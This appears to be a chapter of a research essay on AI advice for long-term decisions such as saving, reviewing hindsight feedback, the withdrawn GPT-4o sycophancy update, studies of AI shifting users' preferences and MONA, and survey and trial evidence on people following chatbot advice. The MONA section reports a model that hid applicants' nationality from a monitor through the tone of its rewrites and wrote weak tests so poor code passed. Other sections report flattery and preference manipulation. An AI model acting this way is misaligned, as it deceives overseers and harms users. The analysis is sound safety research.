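Current models are far more capable than Llama 2, released in 2023, and Llama 3, released in 2024. They may make fewer false claims about a product, but they could also make a misleading forecast more convincing. The audit of GPT-5.2 gives some reason to doubt that immediate ratings make advice favour the present. The model's savings advice favoured the future too much for most of a person's life, although the audit can't show how much of this came from ratings rather than finance books.

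The gap between advice and outcome matters more than the age of the models. A shopper finds out within days whether a television has 8K resolution, so a short simulation can show her nearly everything relevant. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal rating as the simulation covers more time. The largest possible contribution from what it leaves out, as a share of the whole, is

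γ^(N+1)

where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of periods shown. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a simulation of the first five years leaves out up to 74% of the total weight. One that runs for 36 years, until the 29-year-old retires, still leaves out up to 15%. The formula also contains a discount factor, so hindsight doesn't spare the developer from having to choose one.

A simulator may predict distant results wrongly. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors needn't encourage deception, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims and so they can't influence its predictions. Evidence from shopping tasks supports this. When Llama-2-7B acted as its own simulator, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

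But an honest chatbot can still learn to give bad advice if it is trained with a bad simulator. Suppose a saver needs $604,000 after 40 years. If her investments return 5%, she has to save $5,000 a year, but a simulator that assumes 7% will show her reaching the target with about $3,000 a year. Raters will then approve of the lower figure, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it.

A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback can also fail to mention a better option. In one reported failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A, at $950, and model B, at $770, both had them, but the chatbot said that only A qualified. The customer bought A, which met the requirement, and never found out about B. The feedback in training covered only whether the purchased item was suitable, so it did little to encourage the chatbot to mention a cheaper one.

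A retiree who has saved too much is in a similar position. She can see her savings but not the holidays she would have enjoyed at 35. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Ratings from contented retirees could therefore teach a chatbot to recommend too much saving. A simulation can reduce this problem by showing the rater both lives, one with more spending at 35 and one with more money at 70.

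### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A large real-world example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model more sycophantic, so that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged "impulsive actions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

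In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In passages from its longer account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

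OpenAI's account supports the claim that immediate feedback contributed to the flattery, but it doesn't establish how much, because OpenAI changed several things at once, unlike Liang and colleagues, who changed only the feedback. OpenAI is also describing its own mistake, and outsiders can't fully check its account.

How the update passed its tests is just as relevant to long-term advice. A DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after good results in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare their reactions. Those tests relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so flattery that earns a thumbs-up will probably also do well in an A/B test.

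Users noticed the flattery within days because they could see it on the screen, so the quick withdrawal is little reassurance about errors that take decades to appear.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, and that it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still describe language models as trained mostly on ratings from single sessions, but their claim is about the industry in general and doesn't establish what OpenAI now does. They also observe that users who had complained about an overly affirming assistant complained again when it became cold, so a company that corrects for flattery may lose some goodwill.

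"Long-term satisfaction" can also be ambiguous. A user advised to wait five years before starting to save may still be pleased with that advice after three months. To detect that the advice was bad, a developer has to measure or simulate the user's finances as well as their satisfaction.

### How a longer horizon can reward changing the user

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. The companies would measure results such as regret and progress towards a user's goals over days, weeks or longer. The user would choose whether the assistant carries out her requests, thinks a problem through with her or challenges her, and she could always overrule it.

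Delayed results are hard to learn from. A woman's savings at 35 depend on her rent, her health, her pay and hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to tell how much a chat with an AI adviser at 29 contributed. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. It gets worse as the horizon grows, which tempts developers back to signals that arrive quickly, such as clicks.

Even if an AI system's effect on someone's later satisfaction could be measured perfectly, the system could raise that satisfaction by changing what satisfies her instead of improving her life. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about health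 works better than encouraging her to keep good habits. Alice would then end up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

The length of the horizon can decide whether such influence pays. In another of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and after that each one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the totals are:

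| Steps counted | Score for converting Bob |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

A system that counts rewards over one step leaves Bob's preferences alone, while one that counts three or more steps changes them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified world in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the changed person would give higher average rewards, a system with a long enough horizon does better by making the change, however much reward it loses at first.

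The numbers in Bob's case are invented, and the proof concerns the best possible strategy, which a real chatbot may never find. Still, the same logic could apply to savings. An adviser rewarded for a client's contentment over 30 years could help her build a pension that pays for the travel she wants, or persuade her early on that travel is overrated. If persuading her is easier and her ratings are the only evidence of her contentment, training may favour it.

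The horizon could also reward a system for keeping users dependent. If a system gets a reward each month that a user returns and gives a good rating, it gets very little from a woman who sets up an automatic payment and never needs advice again. Anderson and colleagues note that retention targets already reward continued interaction, even when less of it would be better for the user.

None of this requires a system to pursue aims of its own, which is the other sense of long-horizon planning, because training reinforces whatever behaviour came before high scores. But a model that gives up reward now to change someone's reactions later has learned part of the skill that worries safety researchers.

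Short horizons cause problems of this kind too. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that counts only the immediate click will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Flattery may work the same way if people eventually tire of it, in which case OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction should help.

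Designers must also decide which version of the user should judge the result. If the final Alice judges, the assistant can do anything to her that leaves her pleased. If the original Alice judges, the assistant may hold her to old wishes after she has good reason to drop them. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only actions that every possible version of her would prefer to inaction, but in many of their examples this rules out every action. Each of the eight standards they compare either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

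Liang and colleagues avoided the problem because each simulated customer had a fixed requirement, so a chatbot couldn't raise its score by persuading the customer that 8K resolution didn't matter. Hindsight ratings from real users over many years would not have that protection.

### Short optimisation with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train for distant benefits without rewarding schemes that unfold over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for the reward after an action and for everything that follows it:

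score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here each r is the reward at one step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, sets γ to zero and adds an approval score a₀:

score = r₀ + a₀

An overseer supplies a₀ by estimating how useful the action will be in the future. For a savings adviser, the overseer might be a financial planner who reads a message in January and judges whether it will help the client retire comfortably. The adviser gets credit based on that judgement but none for the client's good mood in June. A message that only makes the client easier to please in June therefore earns nothing unless it also fools the planner.

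The Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time, so using nationality would raise the score.

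Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrites. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the rewrite presented her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost none of this signalling. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, which were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

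In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid them in its tone. So the penalty probably didn't teach it to conceal them. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The researchers also had the model write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests so simple that poor code could pass them. As in the Llama-2-7B experiment on customer satisfaction, the worse system had the better training score, since this model scored higher in training than the MONA version but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

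These language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would earn more reward. For the coding task, they told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it had too little to learn. They studied longer sequences in a small grid game, where the system was supposed to push one block into a hole but could score twice by blocking a camera. A longer horizon made cheating more likely. But when the researchers made the overseer's guidance less reliable, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

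MONA's main drawback is that the system can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. In retirement advice, a planner who firmly believes in withdrawing 4% a year might give a low rating to a plan to spend $65,000 a year from $1 million, even for someone who would be better off with it. The adviser would then learn to be too patient, like the planner.

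MONA also doesn't prevent flattery within a single answer, because that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose failures they think developers can still detect and correct.

### Whether the judge should see the outcome

The two remedies conflict on one point, because Liang and colleagues want raters to see what happened after the advice, while Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend only on whether an action looks good beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues tested basing approval on outcomes in a version of the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model finished each case and its results determined the approval. The model being trained soon learned to steer the fixed copy through the tone of the rewrite, and nationality affected the decisions again.

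They cite this as a danger of hindsight feedback and recommend dealing with flattery by other means, such as scalable oversight, which gives people tools to judge work they couldn't assess alone. Liang and colleagues can reply that their chatbots learned to mislead customers from judgements made without seeing outcomes. Neither group tested savings or health advice, or tried the two methods together.

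The better choice probably depends on what the adviser does. A chatbot that answers one question about saving has few chances to set up a later reward, but it can easily give an over-optimistic forecast. Simulated hindsight addresses the forecasting risk, which is the greater one in this case. An agent that talks to a client every week, remembers her answers and moves her money has many more chances to influence her, so rewarding it for her later satisfaction is more dangerous.

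Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer's own prediction. Next, the overseer can consult a more powerful predictor, such as a team of researchers, but must then trust that the predictor is judging the right thing. Basing approval on what the AI achieves in a simulation gives up most of the safety benefit, and basing it on what the AI achieves in the real world amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

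A developer could score a savings adviser on the amount it recommends, not on how it words the advice. The developer would record the client's goals before the conversation, extract the recommended amount from the reply and put only that number into a life-cycle model. The adviser then couldn't raise its score by giving a rosy forecast, using a soothing tone or changing what the client wants. The developer would still have to choose the model's discount rate, and would need human ratings for clarity and tact, which would bring back some of the pressure to please.

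## Studies of people who receive AI advice

Biased advice does harm only if people act on it. The lifetime simulations of GPT-5.2 assume that everyone follows every recommendation, so they can't show what real users do. Some users do follow the advice they get. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio, who asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to reduce his debt or put it in a retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the retirement account, and he did that. Whether that was wise depends on the interest rate on his debt, because clearing a debt at 9% beats an investment that returns 7%.

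### Who asks, who acts and who regrets it

Survey estimates of the share of people who ask AI about money range from a fifth to more than half. Gallup's poll probably has the best sample, since Gallup recruits its panel by random selection. Only 3% of the adults in that poll trusted AI "a great deal" to help manage money (The Commercial Record, 2026). *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) covers the same poll, but the 20% in its title is a share of only those Americans who had sought financial advice.

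Many of the other surveys come from companies that sell financial products or guidance. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that TD Bank's figure rose from 10% to 55% in one year, a jump so large that a change in the question or the sample may explain part of it. *US workers want human review of AI financial advice* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a similar figure from SAVVI Financial, a guidance company. A Harris Poll for the comparison site NerdWallet, described in *Data* (El Issa and Renter), found much lower use, as did a survey by the polling company Verasight, *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026).

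| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | People asked | Used AI for money matters |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Gallup | Edward Jones, an investment firm | 5,075 US adults | about 20% of advice-seekers |
| Verasight | Verasight | 1,000 US adults | 25% |
| Harris Poll | NerdWallet | over 2,000 Americans | 26% |
| J.D. Power | J.D. Power, a data company | 4,000 people | 40% |
| TD Bank | TD Bank | 2,500 consumers | 55% |
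| SAVVI Financial | SAVVI Financial | over 600 US employees | 57% |

More people ask AI about money than act on its advice. In Verasight's survey, 9% of adults said AI had informed a choice about how to budget, save or spend, 5% said it had informed a specific investment, and 4% said it had informed their choice of a financial company. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 36% and 72% of the people who used AI for money matters acted on its advice. In a survey of over 1,000 people by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, two-thirds of those who had used AI for financial advice said they had followed it (Fortune, 2025).

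Of those followers, 80% said the advice helped their finances, but over half of all users also said they had made a bad decision because of AI. If only followers made those bad decisions, more than a third of all users must have said both. People can evidently remember a mistake and still say the advice helped, so asking a general question about whether AI helped is a poor way to find errors.

NerdWallet asked about harm more directly, and 29% of people who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it hurt their finances, while 39% said it helped. The poll included only 496 people who had asked a chatbot about money, so if half of them acted on the advice, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. SAVVI found that one in five later concluded that the advice hadn't accounted for their full financial situation, which is the nearest thing to a measure of regret.

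These answers are all self-reported, so they don't include harm that people haven't noticed yet, such as the cost of starting to save too late.

*Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investors who already pay for advice are the most likely to accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. Having a human adviser may therefore protect people less than one would expect. The survey came from Evergreen.ai, which sells an AI advice app and may benefit from the impression that clients are moving away from human advisers, so it would be worth repeating with a neutral sponsor.

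Much less is known about health. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, a quarter or fewer said they used chatbots for medical advice, and a quarter or fewer for diet and fitness information. These figures don't show whether people acted on what they read.

### Three weeks after a 20-minute conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested whether 2,302 British adults followed advice from AI. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered some questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk for 20 minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which differed in their safety instructions, in how concrete their advice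 was meant to be, and in whether they could see the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose conversations with GPT-4o had also included suggestions. The 16-point difference is more informative than the 75.6%, which partly reflects how readily people say yes to such a question. Someone advised to walk every day who managed two walks could reasonably say she had followed the advice.

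People weren't much more careful when more was at stake. The researchers had language models grade each piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. Over 60% of participants reported following even the advice that was graded highest on these measures. However, most people had brought fairly minor problems and none of the three subjects was money, so a decision about a pension could easily fall outside the range the trial covered.

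Giving GPT-4o access to personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An adviser with a memory could use such details to tailor a savings plan, but they could also make people more willing to accept a poor one. Younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow advice. Young savers have the most to lose from a bad plan. Experienced users may be better off, because their prompts led GPT-5.2 to recommend more saving in simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues.

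In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the AI flattered them, although a broader measure of sycophancy showed no such link. If flattery does cause people to follow advice, training on immediate ratings could make the advice both worse and more persuasive. The trial can't establish that it does, because the researchers didn't vary flattery, and people who are eager to act may also attract more praise.

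Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the groups no longer differed. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details scored slightly higher than those whose chatbot lacked them, but no higher than the hobby group.

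This result is only weak evidence that the advice was bad. Good advice about delayed benefits often requires a sacrifice at first. A woman who starts saving $400 a month, or gives up smoking, may feel worse after three weeks than if she had ignored the advice. A developer who chose between AI advisers by comparing users' well-being at three weeks would be selecting partly for short-termism.

The trial also covered only one conversation, while people like Kendrick consult a chatbot constantly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions for some participants, to a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire for others, and to neither for the rest. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than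 personalisation did. A single session may therefore understate the influence of an adviser that someone has used for years, but five days is too short to show how that influence grows.

Two other trials lasted longer or tested a more specialised tool. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app built to support students' well-being, and found that loneliness and belonging improved slightly, by 0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which people logged their meals every day, which records behaviour better than a question asked weeks later. But only 81 people finished, split among three groups, so comparing any two groups would reliably detect only an effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, and few kinds of dietary advice have effects that large.

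### A chatbot that corrects some biases and creates another

An adviser could also help people resist their own biases. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants faced imaginary decisions that usually bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI. The second could consult a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but their chatbot encouraged them to reflect and didn't give answers.

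One scenario tested the sunk-cost effect, in which money that people can't recover influences what they do next. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, people who had already paid a $300 fee were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than people who had paid a $30 deposit. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The chatbot that encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce the gap, so this result doesn't support the idea that an adviser can avoid paternalism by asking questions and still reduce the effect.

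In another scenario, a taxi driver chose the more reliable of two routes to the airport but got stuck behind a truck. Without AI, the bad outcome raised the share of people who would switch to the less reliable route by 32 percentage points. Requiring people to use the chatbot reduced that increase to 10 points. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for long-term advice, because savers can make the same mistake when they abandon a sound investment plan after one bad year.

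The chatbot also greatly reduced the effect of a random number on people's estimates of how many babies are born each day in the United States. But it could give them the approximate answer, so this result is weak evidence that it improved their reasoning.

The chatbot made people more susceptible to a decoy when they chose a magazine subscription. Everyone could choose online access for $59 or print and online access for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, print alone for $125, which nobody has a reason to choose. Contrary to earlier research, the decoy had no effect on people without AI, but it did affect people who had to consult the chatbot. BIT's own tests suggest that this happened because the decoy changed the chatbot's advice. Without the decoy, the chatbot sometimes warned that the $125 price was a marketing trick and recommended the $59 option. With the decoy, it could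 explain the trick correctly and still recommend the $125 bundle as the most logical choice. The order of the options similarly changed the choices of some small models.

Uneven dropout complicates these comparisons. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to answer, and only 70% of those who had to use it finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. The people who stayed may have been more careful to begin with. For this alone to shrink the sunk-cost gap from 29 to 16 points, the extra people who left the chatbot group would have needed a gap of about 67 points. For the taxi scenario they would have needed about 96 points, which is hardly possible. Dropout may therefore explain some of the chatbot's apparent benefits, but probably not all of them.

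BIT then gave everyone new versions of the sunk-cost and decoy problems, this time without the chatbot. Having used it earlier made no significant difference. People had apparently accepted the chatbot's help without learning to solve such problems themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about her pension once a year may get good advice and still be just as tempted to spend every payday.

None of BIT's scenarios involved a delay, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot affects present bias. A chatbot could point out that a user keeps postponing the same plan, as it pointed out that the hotel fee was gone, but it could also give the user a plausible reason to postpone it again. To test this, researchers could offer people, with and without a chatbot, a choice between a tedious task today and a slightly longer one next week, and then record who did the work.

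### Thirty dollars now or thirty-five in four weeks

An AI adviser may affect people's patience before it gives any advice. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people became less patient when they dealt with an AI agent instead of a person. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*. In the first, participants imagined booking a holiday and asked either a human specialist or a chatbot for suggestions. Everyone waited 20 seconds. Before seeing any suggestions, they chose between a rebate of $30 now and one of $35 in four weeks. Those waiting for the chatbot took the $30 significantly more often and also said four weeks felt further away.

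The researchers' explanation is that people associate computers with speed, and thinking about speed makes their internal clock run faster, so any given delay feels longer. In the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), this would increase the delay D without changing the discount rate k. Someone with a k of 0.0055 values $35 in 28 days at about $30.30, so she waits for it rather than taking $30 now. If the 28 days felt 10% longer, a figure used here only for illustration, the value would fall to about $29.90 and she would take the $30. A small distortion can therefore change the choice of someone who was nearly indifferent.

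Several follow-up experiments support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the computer had been programmed to take extra time over its analysis. It also disappeared when the computer replied instantly, and when the choice gave a calendar date, such as October 17, instead of "one month".

Given those same results, the effect is unlikely to threaten retirement saving. Chatbots often begin to reply almost at once. A reasoning model that takes longer usually indicates that it is working on the problem, much like the computer that took extra time. People also tend to think of retirement as an age or a year, and either may work like a calendar date. Most importantly, a person can reconsider a pension contribution for weeks, long after any effect of a 20-second wait has worn off. The finding seems more relevant to quick purchases, such as when a shopping app offers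 a choice between a discount today and store credit next month.

The stakes were also small. Someone who takes $30 now instead of $35 in four weeks gives up a return of about 640% a year, far more than any pension offers. Like the Kirby questionnaire, the experiment concerns choices that ordinary people often make impatiently.

Even where the effect occurs, it doesn't always make people favour the present. When participants chose between food assistance programmes, those dealing with a computer preferred smaller payments for 15 weeks to larger ones for nine weeks, because the difference in length felt greater. With car loans they preferred shorter terms and higher monthly payments, a choice an outside observer would call patient. On a $30,000 loan at 7%, choosing four years instead of six raises the monthly payment from about $511 to $718 but saves about $2,300 in interest.

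Li and colleagues also found that in 2022, customers of LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loan offers, had shorter car loans than borrowers in the industry as a whole. They adjusted for credit scores, but people who compare loans online may be more eager to get out of debt. The researchers accept that these data can't prove causation.

*A One-Sentence Nudge Against Present Focus* (Aliaev and Kiss, 2025) tested, without any AI, whether a small cue could make people more patient. The experiment offered 210 Hungarian students about €25 at once or 2% to 20% more in two weeks, and paid ten of them for one of their choices. Half the students first read, "Think carefully about all the possibilities that money would provide you." They were slightly more willing to wait, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 210 people, the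 experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a small benefit remains possible. Adding one sentence about the future to a chatbot's reply probably wouldn't change much. A recommendation with an amount and a date may do more, though neither experiment tested one.

### Agreeing with an adviser's reasons

People may also rely on an adviser because it seems to share their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same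 option but gave reasons based on the competing value. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

Participants most often wanted to ask the third chatbot, choosing it 40% of the time. They chose the one that shared only their decision about 30% of the time, and the one that shared both slightly more often. People looking for advice may want an argument they hadn't considered, in terms that matter to them.

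This preference could make a short-sighted adviser harder to spot. Suppose the 29-year-old with $400 to spare cares most about security. A chatbot could tell her to put off saving for five years and spend the money on a training course, because a better job would make her more secure. That advice would sound like her own thinking, whether or not the course is worth it. A chatbot could just as easily persuade someone who loves travel to save too much by describing the trips she will take at 70.

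The experiment is weaker evidence than this example may suggest. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, but a person who scores high on security might still want to take the art residency. Some participants may therefore have picked the third chatbot because it recommended what they wanted to do. Participants also chose which chatbot to ask, which is different from following its advice.

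Participants' preferences changed when the researchers described new tasks in which the chatbot would have a specific role. The chatbot that shared both decision and reasons became more popular relative to the one that shared only reasons. Participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices when the task was to consult one, and in 38% when it was to let one act on their behalf. Many people apparently want an adviser that challenges them but are wary of handing it control. This caution would limit the damage from an agent that moves money by itself, if people stay cautious after months of convenient service.

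### A trial that would follow savers for years

None of these studies followed anyone for longer than seven weeks, and none recorded the finances of people who had followed AI advice for years. Anderson and colleagues point out that chatbot platforms also rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with the problem. Comparing the savings of chatbot users and non-users wouldn't show whether the advice increased savings, because people who ask about pensions at 25 probably save more anyway.

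A randomised trial could answer the question. Researchers would recruit newly hired workers in their twenties and thirties through employers that offer a pension. Before receiving any advice, each worker would write down what she wants money for and when, and choose between several concrete lives, such as one with $100 more to spend each month now and one with a larger income after 65. The researchers would then assign her at random to one of three groups:

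- an ordinary chatbot, used however she likes
- the same chatbot with instructions to ask about her balances, time horizon and wishes before it recommends an amount
- a short printed guide with standard rules about saving

Nobody would receive deliberately bad advice. The researchers couldn't stop people in the third group from using a chatbot at home, so they would have to record how much each group used one. With the workers' consent, they would take contributions and balances from payroll and pension records, so they wouldn't need to ask people whether they followed the advice. They would also need credit records, because a worker who raises her pension contribution and borrows the difference on a credit card may be worse off.

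Such a trial would have to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8σ/d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose saving rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the aim is to detect a difference of half a point. That difference is $250 a year on a salary of $50,000, or about $30,000 after 40 years at a 5% return. Each group then needs about 2,260 people. If only half of them use the tool they were given, the average difference shrinks by half and the number quadruples to about 9,000 per group, or 27,000 in all.

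Within a year, payroll records would show whether the chatbots had changed how much people save. The simulations could then use a measured rate of compliance instead of assuming full compliance. After five and ten years, the researchers could see who had kept up the payments, who had withdrawn money early and who had built up savings while going without things they wanted. They would also ask each worker to choose again between the same concrete lives, and compare her savings with both her original and her new answers. If the advice had changed what she wanted, the two comparisons would differ, and the researchers should report both.

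In a ten-year trial, no chatbot available at the start would still be in use at the end, so the researchers would have to assign people to a way of giving advice and update the underlying model as new ones appeared. The trial would then test whether asking about a user's time horizon and wishes leads to better results than answering straight away, but it would reveal less about any particular model.

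A version of this study with smokers would be faster. Researchers could recruit some smokers who say they want to quit and some who say they don't, assign them to similar chatbots, and use breath tests to check who was still smoking after six and twelve months. Success would mean quitting for those who wanted to quit, and understanding the risks without feeling pushed for those who didn't. The breath test detects only recent smoking, so researchers would need to repeat it at short notice to catch people who stop for a day.
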